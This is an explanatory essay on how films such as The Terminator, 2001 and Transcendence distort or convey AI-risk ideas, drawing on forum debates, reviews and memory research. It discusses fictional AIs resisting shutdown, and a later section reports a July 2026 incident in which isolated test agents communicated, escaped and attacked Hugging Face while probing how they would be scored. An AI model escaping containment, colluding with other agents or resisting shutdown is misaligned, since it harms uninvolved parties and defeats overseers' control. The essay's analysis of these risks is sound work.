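# Popular films and public understanding of AI risk: distortion, and whether partly accurate films do net good

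## The dispute and the ideas behind it

Popular films introduce people who never read research to the idea that advanced AI might be dangerous. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, above all by acting against human interests beyond human control. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network sets out to exterminate humanity. In *Transcendence* (2014), a dying scientist's mind is uploaded to a computer and keeps growing. Both films mix ideas that AI researchers take seriously with details invented for drama. People who worry about AI risk have argued for more than a decade over whether such films help. Some think the mixture misleads the public and makes the subject easy to dismiss as a joke. Others think a partly accurate film is about the best the public will get, and that it reaches people who would otherwise never have heard of the problem.

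A short version of the argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI, in December 2013, just after the trailer for *Transcendence* came out. In *Open thread for December 17-23, 2013* (2013), a page for remarks too small for their own post, somebody linked to the trailer and joked that they hoped MIRI was thinking about how to stop Johnny Depp, the film's star. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI.

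A member called Kaj_Sotala thought the film looked promising. Its makers seemed to know at least something about the subject, and the story looked less morally simple than most Hollywood films, since it was unclear whether the people blowing up AI laboratories were the villains or whether the hero's friends should have copied his mind. A two-hour film for a broad audience has little room for subtleties. So if it conveyed "even a couple of major concepts even semi-accurately" and got a lot of people interested, Kaj_Sotala wrote, that was "still a big win", because viewers could read up on the rest themselves. A semi-accurate popularisation is a treatment of this sort, which gets some central ideas roughly right and others wrong.

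Kawoomba, another member, agreed that a film with a couple of roughly true concepts and some entertainment would be fine, but doubted that this film would meet that standard. A voice in the trailer invites the audience to imagine a machine with "a full range of human emotion", and Kawoomba expected the customary ending in which some stupid gimmick stops the AI. Kawoomba argued that false ideas mixed with true ones can do "large net harm", because the false ideas come with striking pictures while the better account is in "boring forum posts". The comment ends with an imagined conversation in which a stranger hears that someone works on AI safety, thinks of *The Terminator*, learns that this is wrong, and guesses *Transcendence* instead.

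That worry had some basis in how people already talked. In *Transcendence*, a short piece for The Week about the film's trailer, Scott Meslow joked that the anti-technology group in the film had presumably seen *The Terminator* and wanted to avoid being on the losing side of a war with machines.

Kaj_Sotala had two replies. The first was that any viewers a film hopelessly confuses were already "a lost cause", so the film does no harm by confusing them. Reasoning correctly about AI risk requires accepting several counterintuitive claims, in particular that an AI need not work the way all our experience of minds suggests. Kaj_Sotala argued that anyone who can't grasp the easier idea that real AI differs from AI in the movies would probably have failed to grasp those claims too. ChristianKl answered that the film would probably not confuse people hopelessly, but that a lesser distortion could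 still matter.

Kaj_Sotala accepted the point but argued for a lower standard, because non-specialists will always have a more or less distorted picture of any complex subject, be it evolution, climate change or the future of AI. On this view, "the best we can hope for" is that the popularisations getting the most attention are semi-accurate. Kaj_Sotala thought the film looked promising, considering what Hollywood could have done with the material.

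Nobody in the exchange had seen *Transcendence*. They were judging about two and a half minutes of advertising, four months before the release, so their comments are no evidence about the film or its audience. The comments are useful because the positions in them are short enough to analyze.

### The factual claims under the argument

Part of the difference is temperament. Most of it, though, rests on claims that somebody could check.

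The hopeful argument depends on viewers remembering the true concepts and seeing them as real possibilities rather than just parts of a plot. The worried argument depends on viewers remembering the false ideas, and remembering them better than dry text because they are vivid. Both could happen in the same viewer, who might leave the cinema believing that machines could become far cleverer than people, but also that such machines would have feelings and a convenient weak spot. It then matters whether the second belief undermines the first.

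The dispute also depends on how easily people can correct a film's errors. Kaj_Sotala assumes in the first reply that a capable viewer will drop the film's version after meeting a better one. Kawoomba, however, assumes in an imagined conversation that the film's version comes back whenever the subject does, so the specialist spends the conversation clearing it away. The "lost cause" reply also works only if the people a film misleads are largely the same people who could never have followed the argument, and it gives no reason to believe this. If films also mislead busy people who could have followed the argument, such as a legislator with ten minutes for the topic, those people are a real loss.

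The "big win" also depends on viewers going from interest to reading. Kaj_Sotala supported this step with the belief that science fiction has drawn many people into scientific careers, particularly around space exploration, but immediately added that the belief might not be accurate. Even if some viewers do look for more, a film's benefit may depend partly on what other people have prepared for them to find. In *A big Singularity-themed Hollywood movie out in April offers many opportunities*, a later LessWrong thread, the opening poster was amazed that MIRI had published nothing about the film three months before its release. The poster expected that journalists would find nothing to draw on and would dismiss the danger of AI, as the writer Erik Sofge had already done in *Popular Science*.

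The two sides also implicitly disagree about what to compare the film with. Kaj_Sotala compared it with the worse films Hollywood could have made from the same material. Kawoomba's complaint makes most sense if the alternative is specialists explaining the subject without interference. A commenter in the later thread preferred that people dismiss the dangers of AI rather than misrepresent them, which comes close to comparing the film with no film at all. Each of these alternatives is a baseline, and a film's net effect is the good it does minus the harm, measured against a stated baseline. The same film can have a positive net effect compared with a worse film and a negative one compared with no film, so two people who agree about everything it does to its audience can still reach opposite verdicts.

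What the film industry normally produces helps show which baseline is realistic. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, told the science journalist John Horgan that "AI in film is universally awful" and called *Ex Machina* the closest thing to an exception. People on the hopeful side can take this as a reason to welcome any improvement, while those on the worried side can take it as a reason to expect none.

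### The ideas that films borrow

To say that a film is semi-accurate, one needs to know what it would be accurate about. Six ideas come up again and again.

AI risk, in the sense used here, is the danger that people will lose control of an AI system, such as one that has taken over power grids or weapons and that nobody can switch off. A trading program that loses its owner a fortune is a failure, but it isn't AI risk in this sense. The physicist Stephen Hawking discussed control in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article of May 2014 written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

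Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. Suppose a company tells a system to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the system closes them all unread. This follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. The system acts without malice, and a much more powerful system could do the same. A commenter in *A big Singularity-themed Hollywood movie out in April offers many opportunities* compared a dangerous AI to an intelligent hurricane, which could destroy people without hating them or thinking about them. Another repeated an idea from Yudkowsky's writing that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of matter it can use for something else.

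Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to keep a harbour running will both do worse if somebody turns them off, and both can do better with more computing power. Each therefore has a reason to resist being turned off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. In reply to the remark that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, one participant in the 2014 thread said that an AI at an early, vulnerable stage might very well use violence to keep people from destroying it. A machine that fights the people trying to shut it down looks the same on screen whether it hates them or is only trying to finish a job. Films about hostile machines can therefore be partly accurate, showing plausible behaviour but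 attaching the wrong motive to it.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. Hawking and his co-authors imagined a much broader technology that outwits financial markets, invents more than human researchers can, and outdoes human leaders at manipulation. Vice's *The Pop Singularity of Transcendence* quotes the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who held that any meaningful discussion of superintelligence has to start by recognising that it is "not just another technology".

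An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in ability when AI systems improve AI systems. Hawking and his colleagues traced the idea to the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that machines of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. The word "explosion" fits a case in which the first system takes a year to design a better successor and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The steps then take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years, which never add up to more than two years, however many generations there are. If instead each improvement is so much harder to find that every step still takes a year, growth doesn't speed up in this way. The dispute is largely about which pattern is closer to the truth.

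Journalists tend to confuse this idea with the previous one. When HuffPost introduced the first teaser for *Transcendence*, it defined the "singularity" as the moment when AI achieves greater-than-human capabilities. That definition describes a level of ability, while Good's argument concerns the speed of what happens after AI reaches that level.

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. If it worked, a program would have your childhood memories and finish your sentences the way you do. Whether it can work and whether the copy would have experiences are both open questions. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, reviewed the film *Transcendence* in a journal article titled *Film Review* (2014). He counted both among the questions the film raises and noted that nobody knew whether an AI can be sentient.

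The forum members also disagreed about how an accurate film would portray uploading. JoshuaZ agreed with the trailer that an intelligence explosion is dangerous and that a much smarter being can probably do things we cannot imagine. But JoshuaZ thought it ignored two reasons to worry less about uploads. They should stay closer to human ways of thinking than other AIs would, because they start from human minds, and they would have trouble improving themselves, because the brain's design is so messy. ChristianKl thought the film was more likely to overstate the safety of uploads than to understate it, since it would probably not end with all of humanity dead.

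Even the line that bothered Kawoomba is hard to judge as accurate or inaccurate. The novelist Calum Chace, who hoped the film would start a public debate, copied out the trailer's speech. It describes a machine with a "full range of human emotion" and, within a sentence or two of that phrase, says its analytical power will exceed the combined intelligence of everyone ever born. The claim about analytical power is a florid description of superintelligence. The claim about emotion would be a poor guide to AI systems that engineers build from scratch, but it may not be a mistake when applied to a copy of a loving husband. A participant in the 2014 thread saw no reason why an upload shouldn't be able to love.

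### Knowledge, concern and action

People who say that a film "raised awareness" can mean that it changed what viewers know, how worried they are, or what they do. A film can change one of these without changing the others, and a researcher would measure them with different questions. A question about knowledge might ask whether an AI must hate people to harm them, while a question about concern might ask viewers to rate how worried they are about AI causing a catastrophe. Action can also be observed outside a questionnaire, in donations, letters to representatives, career changes, or laws.

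Baum explains how concern might rise without knowledge. People often underestimate the risk of events that have never happened, because they struggle to imagine them. Once they can imagine such an event, they often overestimate the risk because they fear the unfamiliar. A film that gives viewers something to picture may therefore stop them from underestimating a risk but lead them to exaggerate it. Baum thought films like *Transcendence* could help society stop underestimating the risks of new technology. He added that such films should also try to convey an accurate understanding, which viewers don't necessarily gain from being able to imagine a risk.

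The commenters on LessWrong were partly arguing about different things. Kawoomba's complaint was about knowledge, and so was the remark that dismissal is better than misrepresentation. Another participant in *A big Singularity-themed Hollywood movie out in April offers many opportunities* focused more on concern, arguing that the subject suffered more from a lack of attention than from any particular opposing opinion, and that even a polarising film would help with that. Someone asked in reply whether polarisation was an improvement, given that MIRI could at least work in relative peace while nobody was looking. A commenter in the same thread rated as "4⁄10 true" the claim that *Armageddon*, the 1998 film in which a drilling crew saves the Earth from an asteroid, created public awareness of asteroid risk and concern about it. That rating is a guess, and it doesn't cover whether anyone then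 did anything about asteroids.

Hawking and his co-authors also wrote about the gap between concern and action. They used the film to argue that little serious research on the risks was going on outside a handful of non-profit institutes. They compared the situation to receiving a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly tell the aliens to call when they get here, they wrote, yet that was more or less how it was responding to AI.

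The action a film inspires can also be harmful. In *Transcendence*, militants assassinate AI researchers. One LessWrong commenter thought this "not a great meme to spread around", but noted that the killings backfire within the story and speed up what the group wants to prevent. A viewer could come away understanding misalignment well and very concerned about it, and still draw a terrible conclusion about what to do.

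## How a research idea changes on its way to the screen

Suppose a screenwriter wants to film the danger as researchers describe it. A company gives a very capable AI system a goal that doesn't quite match what anybody intended. The system buys computing power and copies itself so that nobody can easily switch it off, and over some years people lose the ability to overrule it. The system has no face and no grudge, and it may never do anything visually interesting. The story also has no obvious final scene. The writer needs somebody for the hero to talk to, a reason for the conflict, a fight that either side could win and an ending within two hours. Adding these changes the idea and can leave viewers with specific false beliefs.

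### A threat with a body

Most people who picture the AI in *The Terminator* probably picture Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays the title character, an assassin with a metal skeleton under human skin. Skynet, the AI that sends the assassin, hardly appears on screen. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, has to explain it to a police psychologist. According to Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, he calls it a "computer defense system" that a company called Cyberdyne built for the American military.

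The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, discussed this habit at four workshops with more than 150 experts. Their review, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), traces it partly to people taking themselves as the model of an intelligent being, and partly to stories giving machines human jobs. The other reason is that film and television need bodies, because actors have to play somebody. The review's examples fit this reason. Its main cases of an AI without a single body are a short story by E. M. Forster and novels by Robert Heinlein and Iain M. Banks. A novelist can easily give a mainframe a voice without having to show the audience something, as a director must.

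The review reports what experts said at workshops and includes no counts. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) counted types of fictional AI. They chose 115 AIs with the help of six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers, and scored them on features such as friendliness, consciousness, network connection and human shape. They then used a clustering method to group AIs with similar scores into four types. The largest group, with 46 AIs, consisted of human-like characters such as Astro Boy. The others were simple machines, "buddies" that help people with a task (often as a vehicle), and infrastructure, meaning networked systems that typically manage facilities.

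Skynet was classified as infrastructure, and HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a buddy. So neither of the two most famous hostile AIs in cinema was grouped with the human-like characters, even though Skynet is famous largely for the human-like robot it sends.

The figure of 46 does not measure the share of human-like AIs that audiences see. Only seven of the 115 AIs came from films, compared with 93 from novels, and nearly all were Japanese or American. The experts also looked for variety, so when several AIs resembled each other, they kept the original and excluded the imitations. Popular cinema produces many imitations, so human-like machines may well be more common on screen than in the sample.

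Osawa and colleagues also found that machines with more general ability, learning and network connection tended to score higher on the scale they labelled "intelligence" and lower on the one they labelled "humanity". These features would also make a real system hard to control, so a writer who makes the machine easier for an audience to relate to will tend to move it away from the kind of system that worries researchers. The finding is only a correlation, and the two scales together capture about 43% of the variation in the scores.

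Someone who believes that dangerous AI looks like a robot can see nothing to worry about in a data centre, or take the clumsiness of present-day robots as proof that dangerous AI is a long way off. The Royal Society had a different worry about this belief. It was concerned that humanoid robots could draw attention away from problems that software was already causing, such as biased or inaccurate automated decisions.

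### From a goal to a grudge

Reese says that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and that it decided on extermination in a microsecond. The dialogue doesn't support the common description of Skynet as an AI that hates humanity.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a fuller account. A captured and reprogrammed Terminator explains that the military removed human decisions from strategic defence and put Skynet in charge on 4 August 1997. Skynet learned "at a geometric rate" and became self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, and Skynet fought back by firing missiles at Russia, because it knew the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies at home.

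skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted both films to argue that the plot is really one of instrumental convergence. Whatever one thinks of comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* in public, this reading of the script is mostly right. A defence system cannot defend anything once somebody has switched it off.

The speeches match instrumental convergence imperfectly, though. Neither gives Skynet a goal that surviving would help it achieve. The sequel also has Skynet become self-aware directly before the conflict, which encourages viewers to think that self-awareness made it want to live, although instrumental convergence doesn't require self-awareness.

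*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) handles this better. HAL reports a fault that two astronauts cannot find, and they withdraw to a soundproof pod to discuss disconnecting HAL. It reads their lips through the window. It then kills one of them and three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, saying that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. The film makes clear what HAL's goal is, who assigned it and why the crew have become an obstacle. HAL says that it is afraid while Bowman disconnects it, so the film leaves open whether it has feelings, but the murders make sense even if it has none.

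*The Matrix* (1999) gives its machines two motives, a practical need for power and a hatred of humans. The rebel leader Morpheus tells the hero that people blackened the sky during a war with the machines, to cut them off from solar power. The machines responded by farming humans for energy and keeping their minds occupied with a simulated world. Nobody remembers who started the war. But the audience mostly meets the machines through Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, who tells the captured Morpheus that humanity is a plague and that he cannot stand the smell. skluug suspects that people who complain about hatred in *The Terminator* may be remembering this speech.

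Giving the machine a human motive can teach viewers that an AI has to be malicious, or at least conscious, to be dangerous. Viewers who believe this will be reassured to hear that a particular system has no feelings. They may also try to make AI safe by preventing it from becoming conscious, even though the danger comes from the goal people gave it and what it would do to reach that goal.

### A fair fight, a single night and an ending

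In *The Terminator*, the human resistance has beaten Skynet by 2029, and Skynet sends a Terminator back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother because it has no better option left. In skluug's view, the films mostly leave out superintelligence. The dialogue mentions "a new order of intelligence", but people and machines fight on roughly equal terms, and the machines never do anything especially clever. The obvious explanation is that there would be no story if the humans had no chance.

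If a hostile AI plans better than any general and expects every countermeasure, people may only be able to act before it attacks. A film that portrays the AI as an invading army can distort how much time people think they would have, because it suggests they could wait for the attack and then organise.

The Royal Society similarly noted that storytelling favours conflict, so writers find frightening futures much easier to make engaging than a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong. The workshops nevertheless found exaggeration in both directions. Stories about AI promise an end to ageing or work, or they present the corresponding fears that people will lose their humanity or become obsolete. Neither sort of story leaves much room for moderate outcomes, in which AI improves some things and damages others.

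Drama also compresses time. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning, 25 days after going online. Researchers who expect an intelligence explosion think the decisive period could be short, but others have described a more gradual process. In a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which skluug discusses, AI systems seek influence because it helps with almost any goal, people come to depend on them, and society breaks down when the systems fail. Christiano counts control of the military as a central example of such influence, so his scenario can end violently, though the loss of control starts long before any violence.

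A viewer who has only seen films where the machine turns on people suddenly may expect everything to be safe until that moment, and everyone to notice when it comes. A slow increase in people's dependence on AI would give no such clear warning.

The story also needs an ending. By the end of *Terminator 2*, the heroes have wrecked Cyberdyne's laboratory and melted down the last of the chips its engineers were working from. This remedy is violent and far too neat, since other laboratories could presumably repeat the work, but it comes at a sensible time, before anyone has built the system. Endings in which the heroes defeat an AI that already has power are more misleading, because they suggest that humanity can make this mistake and recover from it. Baum's review of *Transcendence* stressed the opposite. A catastrophe that is both global and permanent leaves no opportunity to learn from experience,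 so society would have to get the decision right the first time.

Once a film has made money with these changes, studios repeat them. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that studios approve films based on past films, and that "the system abhors originality". The Royal Society quoted her to explain why the *Terminator* series had been shaping ideas about AI since 1984 and was about to get a sixth instalment. If a more accurate film succeeded, studios could copy that instead.

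### Four stories compared with the research

Control, the core of AI risk, is one research idea that reaches the screen largely intact. At the first of the workshops, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control over the technology, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Films vary a good deal in what they add to this idea, as the table shows. The grades are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by one step.

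| Element | *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | *The Matrix* | *Transcendence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the AI turns on people | Simplified: it defends itself, but only after "waking up" | Roughly right: it puts its assigned mission above the crew | Simplified for the machines, which need power; false for Agent Smith, who loathes people | Simplified: the film never settles whether its aims are bad |
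| Resisting shutdown | Roughly right: it attacks when operators try to pull the plug | Roughly right: it kills to avoid disconnection | Simplified: it survives an attempt to cut off its power | Roughly right until the end, when it accepts its own destruction |
| Gaining resources | Simplified: the military hands it the weapons | Not shown: it already runs the ship | Simplified: a sound motive with an absurd method | Roughly right: it acquires money, computers and a laboratory |
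| Superintelligence | Simplified: claimed in dialogue, then a fair fight | Not claimed: one astronaut outwits it | Simplified: it rules the world but loses fist fights | Simplified: it invents wonders, then loses |
| Intelligence explosion | Simplified: a line about learning at a geometric rate | Not shown | Simplified: one line about an AI that spawned a race of machines | Simplified: it rewrites its own code soon after waking |
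| Physical form | False as a picture of the main danger: a robot in human skin | Roughly right: a voice and cameras throughout the ship | Simplified: programs that look like men in suits | Simplified: a face on screens, later a rebuilt human body |
| Invented device | False: time travel | None that the AI depends on | False: people as a source of net energy | False: a mind copied from scans; instant healing by tiny robots |
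| How people win | False: soldiers beat the AI, or heroes destroy one laboratory | Simplified: one man unplugs it by hand | False: a chosen hero gains special powers | False: one virus, which the AI accepts for love |

The oldest film, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is the most accurate, but it also has the narrowest scope, since HAL endangers a few people on one ship and never threatens humanity. *The Terminator* shows the scale of the danger and why an AI might resist being shut down, but ties both to time travel and a killer robot. The two films are partly accurate in different ways, which a simple count of errors would not show.

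An error also matters more when it supports a conclusion about the real world. Errors about time travel are unlikely to affect what people ask of their governments. The energy farm in *The Matrix* is bad physics, because people would need more energy as food than they gave back as heat, but believing in it would lead to few bad decisions. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut reaches HAL's circuits in time to disconnect them. That scene is closer to what is possible, but it may be more harmful because it could lead viewers to expect that people would be able to shut down a dangerous AI in time.

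### What *Transcendence* kept and what it invented

Will and Evelyn Caster are married AI researchers. A member of RIFT, a militant anti-technology group, shoots Will with a poisoned bullet that leaves him about a month to live. Others attack AI laboratories elsewhere the same day. Evelyn steals processors from the couple's laboratory and copies Will's mind into a computer, using the notes of a murdered colleague who had uploaded a monkey's mind. After Will dies, the copy wakes and soon starts to rewrite its own code. When the militants close in, Evelyn connects it to the internet.

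From there the upload commandeers surveillance cameras and the FBI's computers to help catch the militants. It makes millions overnight by trading and uses the money to build an underground laboratory near a poor desert town. There it develops "nanites", microscopic robots that heal the sick but also let it control the people they heal. The FBI and the militants end up on the same side. Evelyn, now frightened, brings the upload a computer virus. The upload, which has built itself a new human body, accepts the virus knowing what will happen. Evelyn and the upload both die, and the internet shuts down.

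Much of the middle of this story fits instrumental convergence. Early on, the upload collects money, computing power and information about its enemies, and it spreads over the internet, which makes it hard to switch off. The reviewer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, pointed out that in the usual version the AI becomes clever enough to talk people out of unplugging it. Evelyn doesn't need persuading, because she believes the upload is her husband. People could plausibly lose control of an AI in this way, which most robot films leave out.

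Baum also found the film's depiction of rushed decisions accurate. Will's injury leaves no chance to consider carefully whether to go ahead, and the attack on the house then rushes Evelyn into putting him online. A real race between AI developers could create similar pressure, particularly if the first system to launch would dominate the rest.

Specialists object mainly to the film's technology. The reviewer for The New Atlantis wrote that quantum computing has nothing to do with AI, and took the film's "quantum processor" as a sign that the makers wanted jargon more than realism. In the film, the data for the upload come from brain scans and electrodes on the scalp, which the reviewer compared to reading a phone book with the naked eye from a thousand miles away. The reviewer thought uploading might be physically possible but would almost certainly require dissecting the brain.

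The nanites are also implausible. Nobody has built machines remotely like them, and robots that repaired flesh within seconds would release enough heat to cook the surrounding tissue. One character says that machine intelligence necessarily lacks emotion and cannot cope with contradictions. The reviewer called this "pat and dangerous nonsense", since engineers were already working on machines that read and simulate emotion.

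Two other experts on the subject, Stuart Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, told radio listeners on Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) what uploading a mind would take and what really worried them about advanced AI. They spoke as critics three weeks after the film's American release, so their expertise could improve the public discussion but came too late to improve the script.

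The two written reviews differ on the ending. According to The New Atlantis, the love story undermines the film's seriousness about the danger. It also requires the audience to accept that the upload really was Will, even though believing this had been Evelyn's mistake. Baum noted that the humans don't defeat the upload, which is in full control and chooses to die. Many commentators expect real systems to be more powerful than the upload. The film shows what Baum called a fairly soft takeoff, meaning a rise to power slow enough for other people to react, whereas in reality there might never be a chance to change course.

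Baum even doubted that the characters were right to destroy the upload, which heals people, cleans rivers and regrows forests. If destroying it meant losing electronics permanently, humanity would be stuck on Earth for at most about a billion years. Baum thought this would be worse than taking a chance on the upload, but that destroying it would be right if the loss were temporary, because people could use the time to think. Even if this reasoning is wrong, a film that prompts it does not present AI as a simple monster.

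Two of the LessWrong members who argued over the trailer each correctly predicted something about the film. Kaj_Sotala guessed that the story would be morally less simple than most, and it is. Kawoomba expected some stupid gimmick to stop the AI, which is a good description of the single virus that disables every computer on Earth.

### What a scientific adviser can change

Jose Carmena and Michel Maharbiz, who develop brain implants and other neural interfaces at the University of California, Berkeley, consulted on *Transcendence*, but the film still shows a mind being copied through the scalp. The reasons film-makers hire scientists help explain how this can happen.

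David Kirby, who studies how science and entertainment interact, interviewed scientists and film-makers and searched archives for *Lab Coats in Hollywood* (2011). He found that film-makers mostly want science that looks plausible within the story, and that accuracy competes with budget, schedule and drama. An adviser can correct terms and equations, improve the look of a laboratory and show an actor how a researcher behaves. Film-makers are likely to follow advice that costs little or gives the director a better scene. They are less likely to change the premise, because the whole film depends on it and the studio has usually paid for the script before the adviser arrives.

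The filmmakers behind *Jurassic Park* (1993) planned to give the velociraptors forked, flickering tongues. The palaeontologist Jack Horner objected because the tongues would have made them look like lizards. In the finished film, a raptor snorts and fogs a window instead, hinting that it is warm-blooded. The change made the scene more accurate and more frightening. But the filmmakers kept the cloning of dinosaurs from blood in amber, because the plot depended on it.

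Kirby also observed that film-makers have more freedom where scientists disagree, since an adviser can then only offer a favoured theory. Scientists disagree about much of AI risk. An adviser can confidently say that scalp electrodes won't capture a mind, but nobody can be as sure how quickly an AI could improve itself. A writer can therefore pick whichever speed suits the plot and find an expert who thinks it possible.

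Scientific advice to filmmakers is usually late and limited, but Stanley Kubrick's *2001* was a major exception. According to Kirby, more than 65 companies, research organisations and government agencies contributed, along with two former NASA specialists on the staff. Kubrick also consulted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Irving Good. It is unclear whether Minsky and Good influenced HAL's coherent motive, because Kubrick and his co-writer Arthur C. Clarke may have wanted it for dramatic reasons anyway. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion doesn't appear in the film.

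A scientist who spends a few days advising a production can remove mistakes that specialists would laugh at. But the beliefs that matter most for AI risk depend on the plot, which is the hardest thing for an adviser to change. These are beliefs about the AI's motives, how evenly matched it is with humans, and whether humans get a second chance.

### Accuracy has a date

Calling a film inaccurate means comparing it with what people know at the time, and knowledge about AI changes quickly. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that many stories dealt either with a very small part of contemporary research or with things "decades if not centuries away from becoming a technological reality". That was a respectable view among experts. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* project page now carries a notice that its content may not represent the latest thinking.

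In July 2026, AI agents left a test environment at OpenAI and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

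METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

AI escape no longer looks like something that happens only in films, but in 2014 a critic could easily have dismissed an AI that gets out of the laboratory and breaks into other people's computers as a film device. The reviewer for The New Atlantis began joking about *Transcendence* at about this point in its plot, when the upload turns out not to need its special processors once it is "loose on the Web", and the joke about the processors still works.

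The details fit the research idea better than they fit any of the films. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. That aim was narrow and had no malice in it, but it led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with setting their task. There was no robot or villain, and the AI was a group of agents rather than a single mind, which is awkward for film-makers. Osawa and colleagues found that fictional AIs that act as a crowd come across as less human, and remarked that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made of many simpler ones.

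The incident was a serious security breach, but it was also far smaller than anything in the four stories, and nobody's survival was at stake. It supports the stories' depictions of AI systems escaping, causing harm while pursuing an unrelated goal and cooperating with each other. It doesn't support the idea of an AI that becomes self-aware and decides to hate people, or of an army of humanoid killers. No one has copied a human mind into a computer, built robots that heal wounds in seconds or travelled through time.

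The grades of other elements could rise or fall. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)*, a reference article, links Skynet to the computerised defence systems and missile shield of the Reagan years, when it was natural to imagine an AI becoming dangerous because generals put it in charge of weapons. The agents of July 2026 had no such authority and went outside the limits of a test. But people noticed and stepped in, so a film in which humans stop the AI would be fairly true to that episode. The same ending would be much harder to defend if the film's AI were a superintelligence.

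## What viewers remember from a film that is partly true

Kaj_Sotala hoped that viewers would keep the true ideas in a film like *Transcendence*, and Kawoomba feared that they would keep the false ones. Psychologists have run experiments in which the same viewer can do both. They used films about history, which can be checked against what really happened.

### An experiment with nine history films

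In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) had students read accurate texts about historical topics and watch five-minute clips from Hollywood films on the same topics. Each clip had one detail that agreed with the text and one that contradicted it, according to *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (Jarrett, 2009).

In the clip from *The Last Samurai* (2003), for instance, American soldiers prepare the Japanese army to put down a rebellion, although Japan had actually hired French advisers. The researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis, lists the errors in all nine films in its announcement, *Historical movies help students learn*. In *U-571*, Americans plan to capture an Enigma cipher machine from a German submarine, but it was the British navy that captured enough material to break the code. In *Tombstone*,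 the gunfighter Doc Holliday kills Johnny Ringo, but Holliday was in a Colorado courtroom the day Ringo died. Viewers could not catch errors like these just by thinking hard about the scene.

Butler's team ran the experiment twice, with 54 American undergraduates each time. *For the last time, ‘Edward III’ is not a sequel!* (Marcus, 2009) reports that 93% of these students had taken a course in which the teacher used a film. Some students watched the clip before reading the text and others afterwards. For comparison, the researchers also tested recall of texts that had no clip. Before a clip, students received either no warning, a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning that described the error and corrected it. A week later, they answered questions about the texts.

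When the film and the text agreed, students who had seen the clip recalled about 50% more correct answers than those who had only read the text. This increase is relative, so if the readers had recalled 40 facts out of 100, the viewers would have recalled about 60. Students also found a text more interesting when it came with a clip, which supports the hope that films make people want to learn more.

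Where film and text disagreed, students often gave the film's version, "sometimes as much as 50 percent of the time" in Butler's words. Other summaries of the experiment give different numbers. The psychologist Jeffrey Zacks (2015) wrote in the New York Times that students who had received a general warning still produced about a third of the false facts. Kuepper-Tetzel (2016), in *Benefits and Perils of Using Movies in Education*, wrote that students were three times as likely to remember the film's error as the correct fact. The figures may well describe different conditions, and Butler's 50% is a maximum, but even a third is a high rate for students who had read the correct facts.

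Many of the students who made these mistakes were confident about them, and some remembered reading the film's error in the text. They had forgotten that the claim came from the film, which was their only reason to distrust it.

The specific warning, a sentence or two before the clip, worked much better than a general reminder. According to the published abstract, it "substantially reduced" the effect. Butler told his university that it "completely negated" the effect, but the abstract's more cautious wording is the better guide.

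### Why the specific warning worked

Students arriving at university already know that Hollywood films alter the facts, so a general warning tells them very little. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* similarly notes that audiences at magic shows lose none of their wonder when told the effects are tricks, because they already knew. *Debriefing works*, a paper on false news stories, notes that governments and social media companies often rely on general warnings because they are cheap.

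A general warning also doesn't help viewers decide which details to doubt. Somebody who doubted everything in *The Last Samurai* would avoid the error about the Americans but lose the film's help with the facts it gets right. According to Scientific American's *I Learned It at the Movies*, students given a specific warning apparently "tagged" the false detail in memory, so that when they recalled the American officer a week later, they also recalled that he should have been French.

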